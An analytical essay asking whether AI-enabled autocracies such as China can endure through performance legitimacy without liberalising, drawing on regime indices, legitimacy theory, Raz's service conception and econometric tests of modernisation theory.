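# Can AI-enabled autocracies last by delivering prosperity? Performance legitimacy and China's growth without liberalisation

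## Autocracy, liberalisation and the argument to be tested

An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a country whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. For decades, many scholars and Western governments expected economic growth to reduce the number of autocracies. They thought that people who earned and owned more would want a say in government, and that rulers would eventually have to grant it. China has since grown close to high-income status under a Communist Party that permits no rival and tightly controls speech, courts and the press. Its record raises the question of whether an autocracy can last by making its people better off. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence makes this easier.

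### Kinds of autocracy

Autocracies differ in who holds power. In one-party states such as China, Vietnam and Cuba, a party fills the important posts and continues to rule after individual leaders leave. In a personal autocracy, a single leader dominates the party, army and courts. Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali came close to this. *The Trap of Liberalized Autocracy* (Brumberg 2002) recounts that Ben Ali claimed 99.4 percent of the vote in 1999, kept the Islamists banned and then arrested human rights activists. In monarchies such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a ruling family holds the highest offices by inheritance.

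Regimes shift between these types. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) describes how some power in Cuba passed from the leader to the party and the army in the late 2010s. Such shifts matter because a ruler with powerful insiders has to satisfy both them and the public, or risk a coup.

Autocracies also differ in how their rulers take office. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but restricts speech, association and the fairness of the vote so heavily that the rulers can make sure they don't lose. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg classifies every country this way each year. Its latest annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), places China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait among the closed autocracies, and Russia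 and Singapore among the electoral ones. The electoral category also includes Venezuela, so it indicates little about how well or how brutally a state governs.

### Liberalisation and democratisation

Liberalisation is a loosening of controls on speech, association, courts or the press. Democratisation is a transition to rulers whom citizens choose in competitive elections. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, draws much the same distinction between liberalisation, which eases repression within an authoritarian regime, and democratisation, which moves the country to a different regime.

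Rulers can liberalise in order to avoid democratising. Brumberg called the systems in Morocco, Jordan, Kuwait, Egypt and Algeria liberalised autocracies. Their rulers gave opponents a voice in parliament and sometimes in the cabinet, and let rival groups build a base outside the state. They played Islamists against secular parties, arbitrated between them, and loosened or tightened the limits on opposition as the threats to their rule changed. Brumberg argued that this was a durable political system rather than a stage on the way to democracy. More than two decades later, V-Dem still classes all five countries as autocracies, with Egypt and Algeria as electoral and the three monarchies as closed.

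Belarus is the opposite case. Alexander Lukashenko won the presidency by an overwhelming majority in a free election in 1994, but neither the courts nor the press could restrain him afterwards. Three years after the election, *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy* (Zakaria, 1997) described the country as a near-tyranny, and V-Dem now lists it as a closed autocracy.

Whether Belarus in 1994 counts as a democracy depends on the definition. Mainwaring includes civil liberties in his, so he doubts that El Salvador in the 1980s qualified, even if its elections were competitive. Zakaria objects that a definition covering every good thing turns "democracy" into a badge of honour. Leaving civil liberties out of the definition helps in studying a country like China, because we can then ask whether growth has loosened censorship without first settling whether it has brought elections.

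Most of the scholars Mainwaring reviewed trace political openings to splits inside the ruling coalition. Some of these splits follow failure, while others follow success, when rulers come to think that they have little to lose by relaxing control and some legitimacy to gain. They can be badly wrong. Bolivia's President Banzer had no sense of being defeated when he began a move to elections in 1977. In Mainwaring's account, he was one of several authoritarian leaders who mistook imposed silence for support. Rulers sometimes take fright and return to repression before an opening has run its course.

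### How researchers score regimes

Any claim about whether rich autocracies liberalise depends on how political regimes are scored. Most cross-country research takes its scores from one of three sources, which measure slightly different things.

Polity assesses the institutions of central government. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, its coders record how a country recruits its chief executive, what constrains that person and how open political competition is. The resulting score runs from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). Polity classes countries scoring −6 or below as autocracies, those scoring +6 or above as democracies, and the mixed regimes in between as anocracies. The main dataset stops at 2018, and the US government stopped funding the project in February 2020.

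Freedom House, a US advocacy and research organisation, assesses the freedom of individuals. Its analysts answer ten questions on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties, scoring each from 0 to 4 and judging countries more on practice than on written law. Freedom House (2026) gives equal weight to the political rights total, out of 40, and the civil liberties total, out of 60, when rating a country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

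V-Dem surveys more than 4,200 scholars and country experts on over 600 attributes of political life. Its electoral index runs from 0 to 1 and measures free elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful. Its liberal democracy index adds the rule of law and checks on the government by courts and legislatures.

The choice of source can affect what a study finds. If a government relaxed censorship and let private associations form but kept its monopoly on office, its Freedom House civil-liberties score would rise while its Polity score would hardly change. Research that relies on Polity therefore mostly tests for democratisation and can miss liberalisation. The sources also classify some countries differently. The Center for Systemic Peace has scored the United States at 0, on the cusp of autocracy, since January 2025, while V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy.

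V-Dem counted 92 autocracies (57 electoral and 35 closed) and 87 democracies (56 electoral and 31 liberal) at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people, some 6 billion, lived in the autocracies. Nord and colleagues caution that 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The population share depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. If India alone were classed as a democracy, the share would fall below 60 percent. Freedom House uses its own method and reaches a similarly bleak result. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) puts the share of people living in Free countries at 21 percent, down from 46 percent two decades earlier.

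V-Dem's researchers use "democratization" for any movement toward democracy, including a loosening within an autocracy that never leads to a free election. Their list of 18 countries democratizing in 2025 is therefore not a list of transitions to elected government.

### What Washington expected of China

In a speech on 8 March 2000, President Clinton made the best-known case that trade and growth would open China's politics. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, which sets and enforces the rules of international trade, and Congress had to decide whether to grant it permanent normal trade relations. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents the speech as the clearest statement of the theory.

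Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, argued that WTO membership would lower the barriers that protected China's state-owned firms, and that workers would leave those firms faster. Because the firms had also run their workers' schools, clinics and shops, the Party would lose many of its means of controlling daily life. Clinton expected people who could now act on their own ambitions to look beyond business: "they will demand a greater say." Cheap phones and internet access would carry ideas that the government could not block, and he compared its efforts at censorship to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. As an early example, he cited the industrial city of Shenyang, where state factories were closing and the authorities could not pay a promised bonus. A mass protest there had led the local government to allow limited voting in local elections.

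The US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, had made the same connection eight days earlier, when she told the Asia Society in New York that American support for China's entry rested on "a broader long-term commitment to human rights and freedoms" (Barshefsky, 2000, *USTR Barshefsky Remarks to Asia Society on China WTO Accession*).

These statements were made to win support for a trade bill and were not careful forecasts. They were also more hedged than later retellings suggest. Clinton conceded in the same speech that membership "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform". He claimed only that economic change would force China to face that choice sooner and strengthen the case for choosing well.

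The idea was older than the bill and was never only about China. Kaire traces it to the economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that reducing the state's economic power through privatisation, deregulation and open trade limits its ability to repress. This is a claim about economic liberalisation, which differs from both political liberalisation and growth, though the speeches of 2000 conflated the three. Kaire's own research suggests that economic liberalisation can happen without the political kind. He estimates that human rights abuses increased in about half of all autocracies after they opened their economies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal. He argues that an open economy strengthens outsiders, which worries regime insiders, so the leader cracks down on the opposition to reassure them.

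Washington has since disowned at least part of the expectation. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) credits President Trump with reversing three decades of "mistaken American assumptions about China", namely that open markets and American investment would draw China into the rules-based international order. This concerns China's conduct abroad, and the passage does not mention democracy within China.

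### AI-enabled autocracy

An AI-enabled autocracy is an autocracy that relies on AI for a substantial part of its control, administration or economic output. This excludes autocracies that make only minor use of AI, such as a few facial-recognition cameras, and all democracies, however much AI they use.

The second exclusion needs some defence, because democracies do adopt authoritarian practices. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) separates authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices, such as pre-emptive intimidation or oversight that exists only on paper. The researchers traced six AI systems from first idea to current use, including a network of licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China; the others came from the Netherlands, Israel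 and Russia. They had expected the features that enable abuse to differ markedly between regimes, but found the same ones in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. These were administrative data that police use for their own purposes, gaps in regulation, and human reviewers who fail to review. Six systems, picked partly because public documents on them exist in English, cannot establish how common this is. They are enough to show that the presence of a surveillance tool does not identify the type of regime, which depends on whether citizens can vote out the government that runs the tool.

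AI may also change who has influence inside a regime. Kaire points to Xi Jinping's efforts to bring China's AI sector under central control, where one of his closest allies heads the commission that oversees it. If the industry produces a new elite that owes its success to the leader, the leader would depend less on the established elite. Kaire only suspects this and says that nobody yet knows how far it goes.

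### The argument

The case for a durable AI-enabled autocracy has four premises:

1. Enough citizens and officials accept an autocracy that delivers.
2. Growth does not by itself bring liberalisation.
3. An autocracy can keep delivering.
4. AI strengthens its delivery, its control, or both.

Therefore such a regime can last without liberalising.

"Delivers" covers growth, order and public services. Performance legitimacy is people's acceptance of a government's right to rule because it delivers these things. "Enough" means enough people that opponents cannot gather the numbers or the force to remove the rulers, which may be less than a majority. The premise includes officials because they staff the police, the ministries and the censor's office, and because coups come from inside the government.

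The claim that growth alone is not enough to produce political liberalisation is aimed at modernisation theory, the view that economic development makes countries more likely to become or remain democratic. The claim is limited, and could hold even if growth made liberalisation more likely in many countries.

It is harder for a government to keep delivering prosperity than to deliver it once. After it has lifted its people out of poverty, they take that for granted, and the government must find the next source of growth or something else they value as much.

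AI could help an autocracy last in two ways. It might raise output and improve services, giving the regime more to hand out. Or it might make surveillance and censorship cheaper and more precise, letting the regime survive with fewer supporters. Only the first works through prosperity. A rich autocracy that survived mainly because its police could find every organiser in advance would be durable, but not because of its wealth.

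The conclusion is only that an autocracy can last this way, so it doesn't imply that most will, and the fall of one would not refute it. It also assumes that nothing outside the premises, such as a lost war or a botched succession, brings the regime down first. The regime must last without liberalising, which is a stricter test than lasting without democratising. A ruling party that freed the press and the courts but never faced a competitive election would have kept power, though not in the way the argument describes.

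## What performance legitimacy is

The argument that an AI-enabled autocracy could last starts from the premise that citizens and officials will accept a government that delivers prosperity. People go along with governments for many reasons, and only some of them amount to legitimacy. The word "legitimacy" can also refer either to what people believe about their rulers or to what those rulers are morally entitled to do.

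### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standing

Social scientists mostly use "legitimacy" to mean a belief. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) asked why people obey commands. They may obey out of habit, affection for the ruler or desire for material gain, or because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative. He thought habit, affection and gain, even together, were too unreliable a basis for a system of rule. Normally people also believe that whoever gives the orders has a right to give them, and Weber called this belief legitimacy. It can rest on law, tradition or charisma, the exceptional qualities that followers see in a leader.

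Philosophers more often use "legitimacy" to mean a government's moral standing, which doesn't depend on what its subjects think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys views on which a government is legitimate in this sense if its use of force on citizens is justified, or if it actually has the right to rule that it claims. A government can have public support without this standing, as when people who have heard only propaganda revere a tyrant. It can also have this standing even if the voters who fairly chose it despise it.

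Performance legitimacy is the acceptance that a government earns by delivering results. It is a belief, so saying that the Chinese Communist Party has it describes Chinese opinion and leaves open whether that opinion is right. Some scholars object that a "legitimate autocracy" is a contradiction in terms. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, replies that the objection does not apply to legitimacy in Weber's sense, which involves no moral judgement.

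Weber's definition leaves out whether a government meets its citizens' own standards. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. Suppose that citizens think only a government that keeps the hospitals running deserves to rule, and that censors hide the hospitals' collapse. The citizens go on believing in their government, so it is still legitimate by Weber's definition, but not by Beetham's, because it no longer meets their standard. An autocracy that controls the news can maintain this belief for some time after it stops performing well.

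### Legitimacy, fear, habit and payment

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, in *Politics of Legitimacy*, distinguishes three grounds on which people may accept a state's right to rule. Ideological legitimacy rests on the values the state upholds, procedural legitimacy on a recognised process such as regular competitive elections, and performance legitimacy on the state's capacity to provide public goods. Real governments mix all three. The differences show up in bad times. A devout communist may accept Party rule through a famine, and a voter whose side has just lost an election may accept the winner. Someone who accepts a government because her income keeps rising has less reason to do so once it stops rising.

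Obedience from fear, habit or payment involves no belief in anyone's right to rule, though from outside it can look the same as obedience that does. A frightened person stops obeying when the police lose control. A person who obeys from habit may never have asked whether the government has a right to command. An official who serves for the salary may leave for a better offer, and Weber thought that a ruler whose staff stayed only for material advantage was in a fairly unstable position. He also noticed that whole groups can fake loyalty. If a ruler's guards share his interests and his subjects are helpless, he can even stop claiming legitimacy to them, though it still matters why the guards obey him.

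Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, doubts that performance legitimacy is really legitimacy. She argues that approving of leaders and their programmes is different from granting them a moral right to rule. Weber devised his categories to explain why some regimes keep the public's acceptance even when they perform badly, and support that ends when results worsen cannot explain that. Perry is right that satisfaction alone does not make a regime legitimate, but Weber's own account includes a legitimacy that depends on results. He wrote that a charismatic leader who fails for too long to benefit his followers will probably lose his authority, and he gave the Chinese emperor as an example. Defeat, drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because such disasters were seen as a sign that he was not a legitimate "Son of Heaven".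 Roy (2022), in *The Mandate of Heaven*, traces this way of thinking to the 11th century BC, when the Zhou dynasty used it to justify overthrowing the Shang. People who thought this way held a coherent, if fragile, belief that a ruler had a right to rule but could forfeit it by failing.

The political scientist David Easton drew a related distinction, which Gerschewski applies to autocracies. People give specific support in return for having their demands met. They give diffuse support because of what the regime is or represents. Diffuse support lasts longer, and can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, tradition, a leader's charisma or a threat from abroad. Gerschewski puts performance under specific support, but people can give specific support without believing that the government has a right to rule. A pensioner might back a government only for the sake of her pension. She would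 not then feel bound by an order that went against her interests, as she would if she thought the government had earned its authority.

Gerschewski argues that stable autocracies rest on three pillars, and he matches each to a threat:

- Legitimation wins over ordinary citizens, who might otherwise rise up.
- Repression, the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions, stops the opposition from organising. It runs from violence against demonstrators to surveillance and, in its softest forms, to denying people jobs or education.
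- Co-optation ties people with strategic power, such as generals and business leaders, to the ruling elite, often through patronage and corruption.

His concept of legitimation is broader than Weber's, which rests on belief. It aims at active consent but also counts passive obedience and toleration, which people can give out of fear as easily as conviction. The pillars also reinforce each other, so we can't tell from a regime's survival how much each contributed.

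East Germany is one of Gerschewski's examples. In the 1970s its government came under pressure to give up its utopian promises and focus on performance, but it failed to deliver. People saw a growing gap between official claims and their own lives, and in Gerschewski's account their disenchantment finally brought the regime down.

### Huntington's dilemma

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Third Wave*, studied the countries that became democracies in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought that autocracies faced a "performance dilemma", which runs roughly as follows:

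1. A modern autocracy rests its claim to rule almost entirely on performance, because it has no accepted procedure for choosing rulers and its ideology has lost its hold.
2. If it performs badly, people turn against the regime itself.
3. If it performs well, it either finishes the job that justified it or produces a richer and better educated public with new demands.
4. So its legitimacy declines whether it fails or succeeds.

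The claim that failure discredits the whole regime depends on a contrast with democracies, where voters, unlike people under a dictatorship, can replace the government and keep the system. Huntington's best example is Spain. In the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, unemployment averaged about 3 percent and the economy grew by about 7 percent a year. In the first years of democracy, unemployment rose to 20 percent and growth fell below 2 percent. Yet the share of Spaniards who thought democracy the best system for their country fell only from 77 percent in 1978 to 69 percent in 1980, and by 1983, after they had voted in a new government, it had risen to 85 percent. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, Huntington counts authoritarian regimes' failure to maintain performance legitimacy, mostly for economic reasons, among five major factors behind the transitions to democracy.

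Elections do not protect a democracy forever. Huntington also praised Venezuelans for remaining firmly committed to elections in 1983 even though they were fed up with their leaders, but Venezuela is now an electoral autocracy.

Spain also supports the claim that success does not save an autocracy. Franco's government delivered growth, and Spaniards came to rate it more favourably over time, but they did not want it back. Huntington found the same mixture of nostalgia and commitment to democracy in Portugal, Brazil and Peru. His five factors include the global growth of the 1960s, which raised living standards and education. *Performance Legitimacy*, an article in the student magazine The Politic, reports the political scientist Yuchao Zhu's argument that more transparent and accountable officials make the state's mistakes easier to see, so each further improvement earns it less legitimacy.

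Even so, the claim about success is the weakest in the argument. A government can finish defeating an insurgency or lifting a country out of poverty, but running hospitals and keeping the streets safe are ongoing work. Authoritarian regimes also constantly devise new missions to win loyalty, according to The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*. Russia's turn to nationalism is one example.

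Autocracies also probably rely less on performance than Huntington thought. In 2015 Wang Qishan, who ran the Chinese Communist Party's anti-corruption campaign, told foreign dignitaries that the Party's legitimacy came from history and from the will and choice of the people. Perry points out that he did not mention performance. An official's claim is poor evidence of what the public believes, but it suggests that the Party does not want to depend on growth alone. The dilemma also concerns only legitimacy, and a regime that has lost its legitimacy may survive through repression and co-optation.

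In Zhao's account, as The Politic summarises it, the Party kept a high level of legitimacy under Mao through ideology, even as Mao's programmes brought economic disaster. By the mid-1980s most urban Chinese no longer believed in communism, and the Party had to rely more on growth. Zhao called performance legitimacy "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises", and thought that breaking them would trigger an immediate political crisis. A growth target has a deadline, unlike the promise of communism. But China's growth, after averaging about 10 percent a year for three decades, had fallen to 7.4 percent by October 2012, and the Party is still in power. One possible reason is that people adjust their expectations.

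### How expectations catch up with growth

A simple model shows how this could work. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate for any country. Let

support = c + b(g − e)

where g is the year's growth in percent and e is the growth that people expected. The constant c is the support that remains when growth merely matches expectations, for instance because people are proud of their country or believe in the regime's ideology. The constant b measures how strongly people react to a surprise. Each year, e closes half its gap with g.

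Suppose people expect 6 percent growth and the economy grows by 10 percent a year for a long time. Then growth drops to 5 percent and stays there.

| Year | Growth (g) | Expected growth (e) | Gap (g − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, first year | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Boom, second year | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Boom, third year | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Boom, after many years | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Slowdown, first year | 5 | 10 | −5 |
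| Slowdown, second year | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Slowdown, third year | 5 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

Growth of 10 percent doubles the size of the economy about every seven years, but once people expect it, it no longer adds to support, which returns to c. If growth then slows to 5 percent, support falls below c, even though most governments would welcome that rate. If each percentage point of surprise moves support by two points, support is 10 points below c in the first year of the slowdown, 5 points below in the second and 2.5 in the third.

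The danger therefore comes early, because the public lowers its expectations within the first couple of years. Whether a regime survives that long depends on c and on its police. Steady growth, however fast, cannot keep support above c. Expectations rise by half the gap each year, so to stay 2 points ahead of them the regime would have to raise the growth rate by 1 point every year, which no economy can do for long.

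A regime that promises AI-driven growth can therefore disappoint people even if AI raises growth. Suppose growth and expected growth are both 5 percent, and AI lifts growth to 7 percent. If the regime had promised nothing, growth would exceed expectations by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, so the boost to support would soon fade. If it had promised 9 percent and people had believed it, the same 7 percent growth would fall short of expectations by 2 points, then 1, then 0.5. AI could lift support for longer only if it kept accelerating growth, or if it improved things that people value apart from the growth rate, such as medical care.

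The model probably understates how long people remember good times. Gerschewski cites research by Beatriz Magaloni on Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party gained support in times of growth and ruled for decades. Younger voters, who had not lived through the good years, removed it in 2000. In the model, the support gained in those years would have faded long before then. A long run of success may thus raise c, as people come to trust the regime and not just its latest results. It may also lower c, if Huntington is right that a richer and better educated public wants a say in government. Either way, the growth rate alone is a poor guide to support, although Gerschewski proposes it as one measure of specific support.

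### A contented citizen who cannot complain

Imagine a woman who runs a small business in a fast-growing city. The trains, the schools and her income have all improved, and she sincerely thinks the government has earned the right to rule. She would be jailed for criticising it in public, but she has no wish to criticise it.

Her acceptance is performance legitimacy because it does not depend on the threat, and she would still accept the government if the threat disappeared. Her neighbour behaves the same way and gives pollsters the same answers, but he obeys from fear and would join a protest if it were safe. It is hard to tell the two apart in practice, and researchers have had to invent survey methods to do so.

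The threat still affects her. It has silenced people who might have told her about a badly built school or a corrupt contract, so her belief is sincere but untested. If growth stopped and she changed her mind, the law would keep her quiet too. The regime would then rely on repression, although its performance had been enough until then.

Her contentment does not settle whether the government has a moral right to rule. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as living without anyone having the power to interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they use it. By that standard she is unfree, however kindly the government treats her. Immanuel Kant rejected any right to revolution but insisted that citizens must be free to say publicly what they think the ruler has got wrong. On the Stanford Encyclopedia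 of Philosophy's reading of Kant, a ruler who forbids such criticism loses legitimacy, though citizens must still obey.

### A ruler who always delivers and can never be removed

A hypothetical ruler has an AI system that manages the economy and the hospitals better than any elected government could, year after year. Everyone is pleased, and nobody can ever remove the ruler. The ruler's performance legitimacy could hardly be stronger, but do the results also give the ruler a moral right to rule?

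One of the best arguments for saying yes comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who restated and defended what he called the service conception of authority in *The Problem of Authority*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its central test is whether people comply better with the reasons they already have by following an authority's directives than by deciding for themselves. In a drought, for example, every household in a city has reason to help keep the reservoir from running dry, but none can work out its fair share. If the AI system sets rations, and households that follow them serve that aim better than households that guess, the households are obliged to follow them. The rations then replace each household's own judgement on the matter instead of being one more thing to weigh. The test does not mention elections, so if the AI system were better at everything, the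 ruler's authority might seem to cover almost everything.

Raz's theory gives the ruler less authority than that. The ruler has authority only over the people and matters for which the test is met, and Raz excludes matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, such as, perhaps, whom to marry. The authority also lasts only as long as the service does, so if the AI system began to fail, the ruler would lose the right to be obeyed but keep the power to compel obedience. The theory cannot justify making the ruler impossible to remove, though it may justify following this month's water ration.

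Citizens also have to be able to tell whether they are well served. Rost argues that Raz's theory depends on people being able to judge an authority's record, and that they may be unable to when the authority is vastly more capable than they are. Autocracies add an older problem, the ruler's control of information. The thought experiment assumes that the ruler's system delivers prosperity, but citizens have little independent evidence of this if the same system compiles the growth figures and filters the news.

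Democratic critics object even to a ruler who really is infallible. David Estlund, as Rost recounts, calls the step from knowing best to having the right to command the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to make her eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys other critics who argue that legitimacy takes more than knowing best. Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's theory fails to account for the lack of a sharp division, in a democracy, between the people who make binding decisions and the people bound by them. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Cristina Lafont holds that citizens are owed a justification for the laws they live under and need not defer blindly even to a correct answer.

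Defenders of rule by results have replies. Raz answered that the expert/boss objection shows that knowledge is not enough for political authority, but not that it is unnecessary. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall go further and measure legitimacy by how close a society comes to an ideally equal distribution, so giving up political equality does not reduce legitimacy if it produces more equality overall. The case for rule by results is perhaps strongest in an emergency such as a pandemic, when many lives are at stake, the evidence about what to do is solid and democratic institutions are failing to act.

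Most political decisions are not like that. Fabienne Peter argues that the evidence often does not single out one right decision, and that in such cases superior knowledge does not settle who should decide. An AI system might predict exactly how much growth a city would lose by closing its dirtiest factories, but residents could still reasonably disagree about how much growth clean air is worth.

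The dispute is about whether having no say in government is a wrong in itself. If political equality is valuable only for its results, a ruler who always produced better results would have a right to rule, but if it is valuable for its own sake, no amount of growth can make up for its absence. Even someone who cares only about results has little reason to make the ruler irremovable, since citizens would rarely use the power of removal while the AI system delivered prosperity and would badly need it if the system stopped doing so.

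## Does economic growth lead autocracies to democratise?

The second premise of the argument, that growth does not by itself bring liberalisation, seems to conflict with modernisation theory. But modernisation theorists make three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- The correlation claim: rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones.
- The transition claim: an autocracy becomes more likely to democratise as it gets richer.
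- The survival claim: a democracy becomes less likely to collapse as it gets richer.

Only the transition claim, that growth leads autocracies to democratise, counts against the premise. If wealth only helped existing democracies survive, it would not endanger a rich autocracy. Almost all the research is about democratisation and can miss liberalisation that stops short of democracy, so it tests the premise only indirectly.

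### Lipset's correlation

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset reported a strong correlation between income per head and democracy across the world. Bates (2012) credits him with laying the foundations of modernisation theory in comparative politics. Lipset thought industrialisation, urbanisation, wealth and education rose together, and that the social changes they caused led to democracy. He meant this as a tendency, so a few poor democracies and rich autocracies do not refute it.

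Richer countries are more likely to be democracies. Boix (2011) reports in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* that 94 percent of countries with incomes above $10,000 a head held free and competitive elections in 1999, compared with 18 percent of those below $2,000. The correlation has been less steady since 1973, when oil began to make several autocracies very rich, but it remains clear among countries that produce little oil or gas.

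In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found support for the survival claim but not for the transition claim. Rich democracies seldom collapsed, while autocracies became democratic for reasons that seemed unrelated to income. This alone would produce Lipset's correlation. Suppose that every autocracy, rich or poor, has a 2 percent chance of democratising each year, and that democracies collapse at a rate of 6 percent a year in poor countries and 0.2 percent in rich ones. In the long run, 25 percent of poor countries and 91 percent of rich ones will be democracies, even though growth never caused a single transition. (The rates are invented.)

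Przeworski and other colleagues were blunter in a 2000 book. They found no level of development at which democracy became predictable, and concluded that modernisation theory had "little, if any, explanatory power". If they were right, growth would not undermine an autocracy at any level of income.

### Comparing each country with itself

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Income and Democracy*, went on to challenge the idea that income causes democracy at all. The four economists, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2008, suspected that history had made some countries both rich and democratic. They estimated the following equation, mainly on data from 1960 to 2000 at five-year intervals:

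d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + γ·y(i,t−1) + β·x(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t)

- d(i,t) is the democracy score of country i in year t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main source is Freedom House's political rights index.
- d(i,t−1) is the score five years earlier, and α measures how far it persists.
- y(i,t−1) is the natural logarithm of income per head five years earlier. Its coefficient, γ, is the effect in dispute.
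- x(i,t−1) stands for other characteristics that change over time, such as education and population, and β for their effects.
- μ(t) is a time effect, which absorbs anything that moves all countries together, such as the end of the Cold War.
- δ(i) is the country fixed effect, a separate baseline for each country, which absorbs anything about it that does not change.
- u(i,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

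Earlier researchers had mostly left out δ(i). When Acemoglu and colleagues did the same, they estimated γ at 0.072, with a standard error of 0.010. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) At that estimate, a 10 percent rise in income is associated with a democracy score about 0.007 higher five years later. Because α was 0.706, about 71 percent of each gain carries over into the next period, and the total rise eventually reaches 0.007/(1 − 0.706), or about 0.024. That is small compared with the 0.5 gap in democracy scores between the United States and Colombia.

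Adding the country fixed effects reduced γ to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. With Polity's scores instead of Freedom House's, γ was −0.006.

To see why the effect vanished, suppose that the United States and Colombia both doubled their incomes and neither changed its politics. Without fixed effects, the estimated effect of income would still be positive, because the richer country is more democratic. With fixed effects, each country is compared only with its own average, so γ depends on whether a country becomes more democratic than its average when it becomes richer than its average. Neither country does in this example, so γ is zero.

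The range within two standard errors of 0.010 runs from −0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original 0.072, although the economists describe their estimate as fairly precise. Some of their other estimates exclude 0.072 more clearly. One of these corrects for a known bias that arises when a model with both fixed effects and a lagged score is fitted to a short run of data. It gives a γ of −0.129, with a standard error of 0.076.

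Fixed effects cannot remove influences that change over time, and they cannot rule out that democracy affects income. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used instruments. An instrument is something that shifts a country's income but has no other connection to its politics, so any political change that follows it must have come through income. They tried two:

- The country's savings rate in an earlier five-year period. Saving raises later income, and there is no obvious reason why it should directly change political institutions. This gave a γ of −0.035, with a standard error of 0.094.
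- The incomes of the country's trading partners, weighted by how much it trades with each. A boom in Germany raises incomes in the countries that sell to Germany. This gave −0.213, with a standard error of 0.150.

The economists admit that neither instrument is perfect. People may save less when they expect a coup, and democratic trading partners may spread democracy as well as income. But controlling for the partners' democracy scores made little difference, and neither instrument showed any sign of a positive effect.

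Rich countries today tend to be democratic, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries that grew more between 1500 and 2000 also became more democratic. To explain this, they propose that countries set off on different paths at "critical junctures", such as colonisation, independence or the collapse of feudalism. In the north-eastern United States, Europeans settled thinly populated land as smallholders, and their society suited both representative government and new industries. In Peru and Bolivia, colonial landowners relied on forced Indigenous labour, and the resulting society was poorly suited to either. In their account, income and democracy then moved together for centuries without one having to cause the other.

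To test this, the economists controlled for each country's date of independence, the limits on its executive at that time, and its religions. The 500-year coefficient on income growth fell from 0.134 to 0.047. Among former colonies, the link disappeared once they also included population density in 1500, which had influenced where Europeans settled. These results fit their explanation, but they concede that income might also cause democracy over centuries. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, adds that colonial history and the origin of a country's legal system together predict less than a fifth of the variation in regimes today. Panama and Indonesia were deadly to European settlers, which should have left them with bad institutions, yet both have been democracies for decades.

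### Two centuries of data

Boix and Susan Stokes had already replied to Przeworski in 2003. When they extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century, income predicted both transitions to democracy and the survival of democracies. The starting date matters because nearly all wealthy countries were full democracies soon after 1945, so a postwar sample leaves out many of the transitions that modernisation theory is about.

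Boix (2011) then challenged Acemoglu and colleagues with data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000, using the same fixed effects for countries and years. At ten-year intervals, γ was 0.124 and α was 0.374, so one unit of log income eventually adds 0.124/(1 − 0.374), or about 0.2, to the democracy score. Doubling income adds only 0.69 of a unit on the natural logarithmic scale, so its effect is about 0.14, or almost 3 points on Polity's scale from −10 to +10, rather than the 0.2 that Boix gives. Acemoglu and colleagues had also found no effect in data going back to 1875, but that sample had only 25 countries, with six observations each.

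Boix's four instruments are less convincing than his longer data. The trade measure was statistically weak and gave no positive effect once he added year effects. The other three gave positive effects. Two are based on how rich each country was in 1850, and the third on its people's genetic distance from other populations, which was correlated with income in 1850 but not with democracy. These three are valid only if the countries that were ahead in 1850 had no other reason to democratise sooner, and according to the critical-junctures theory, they did have one.

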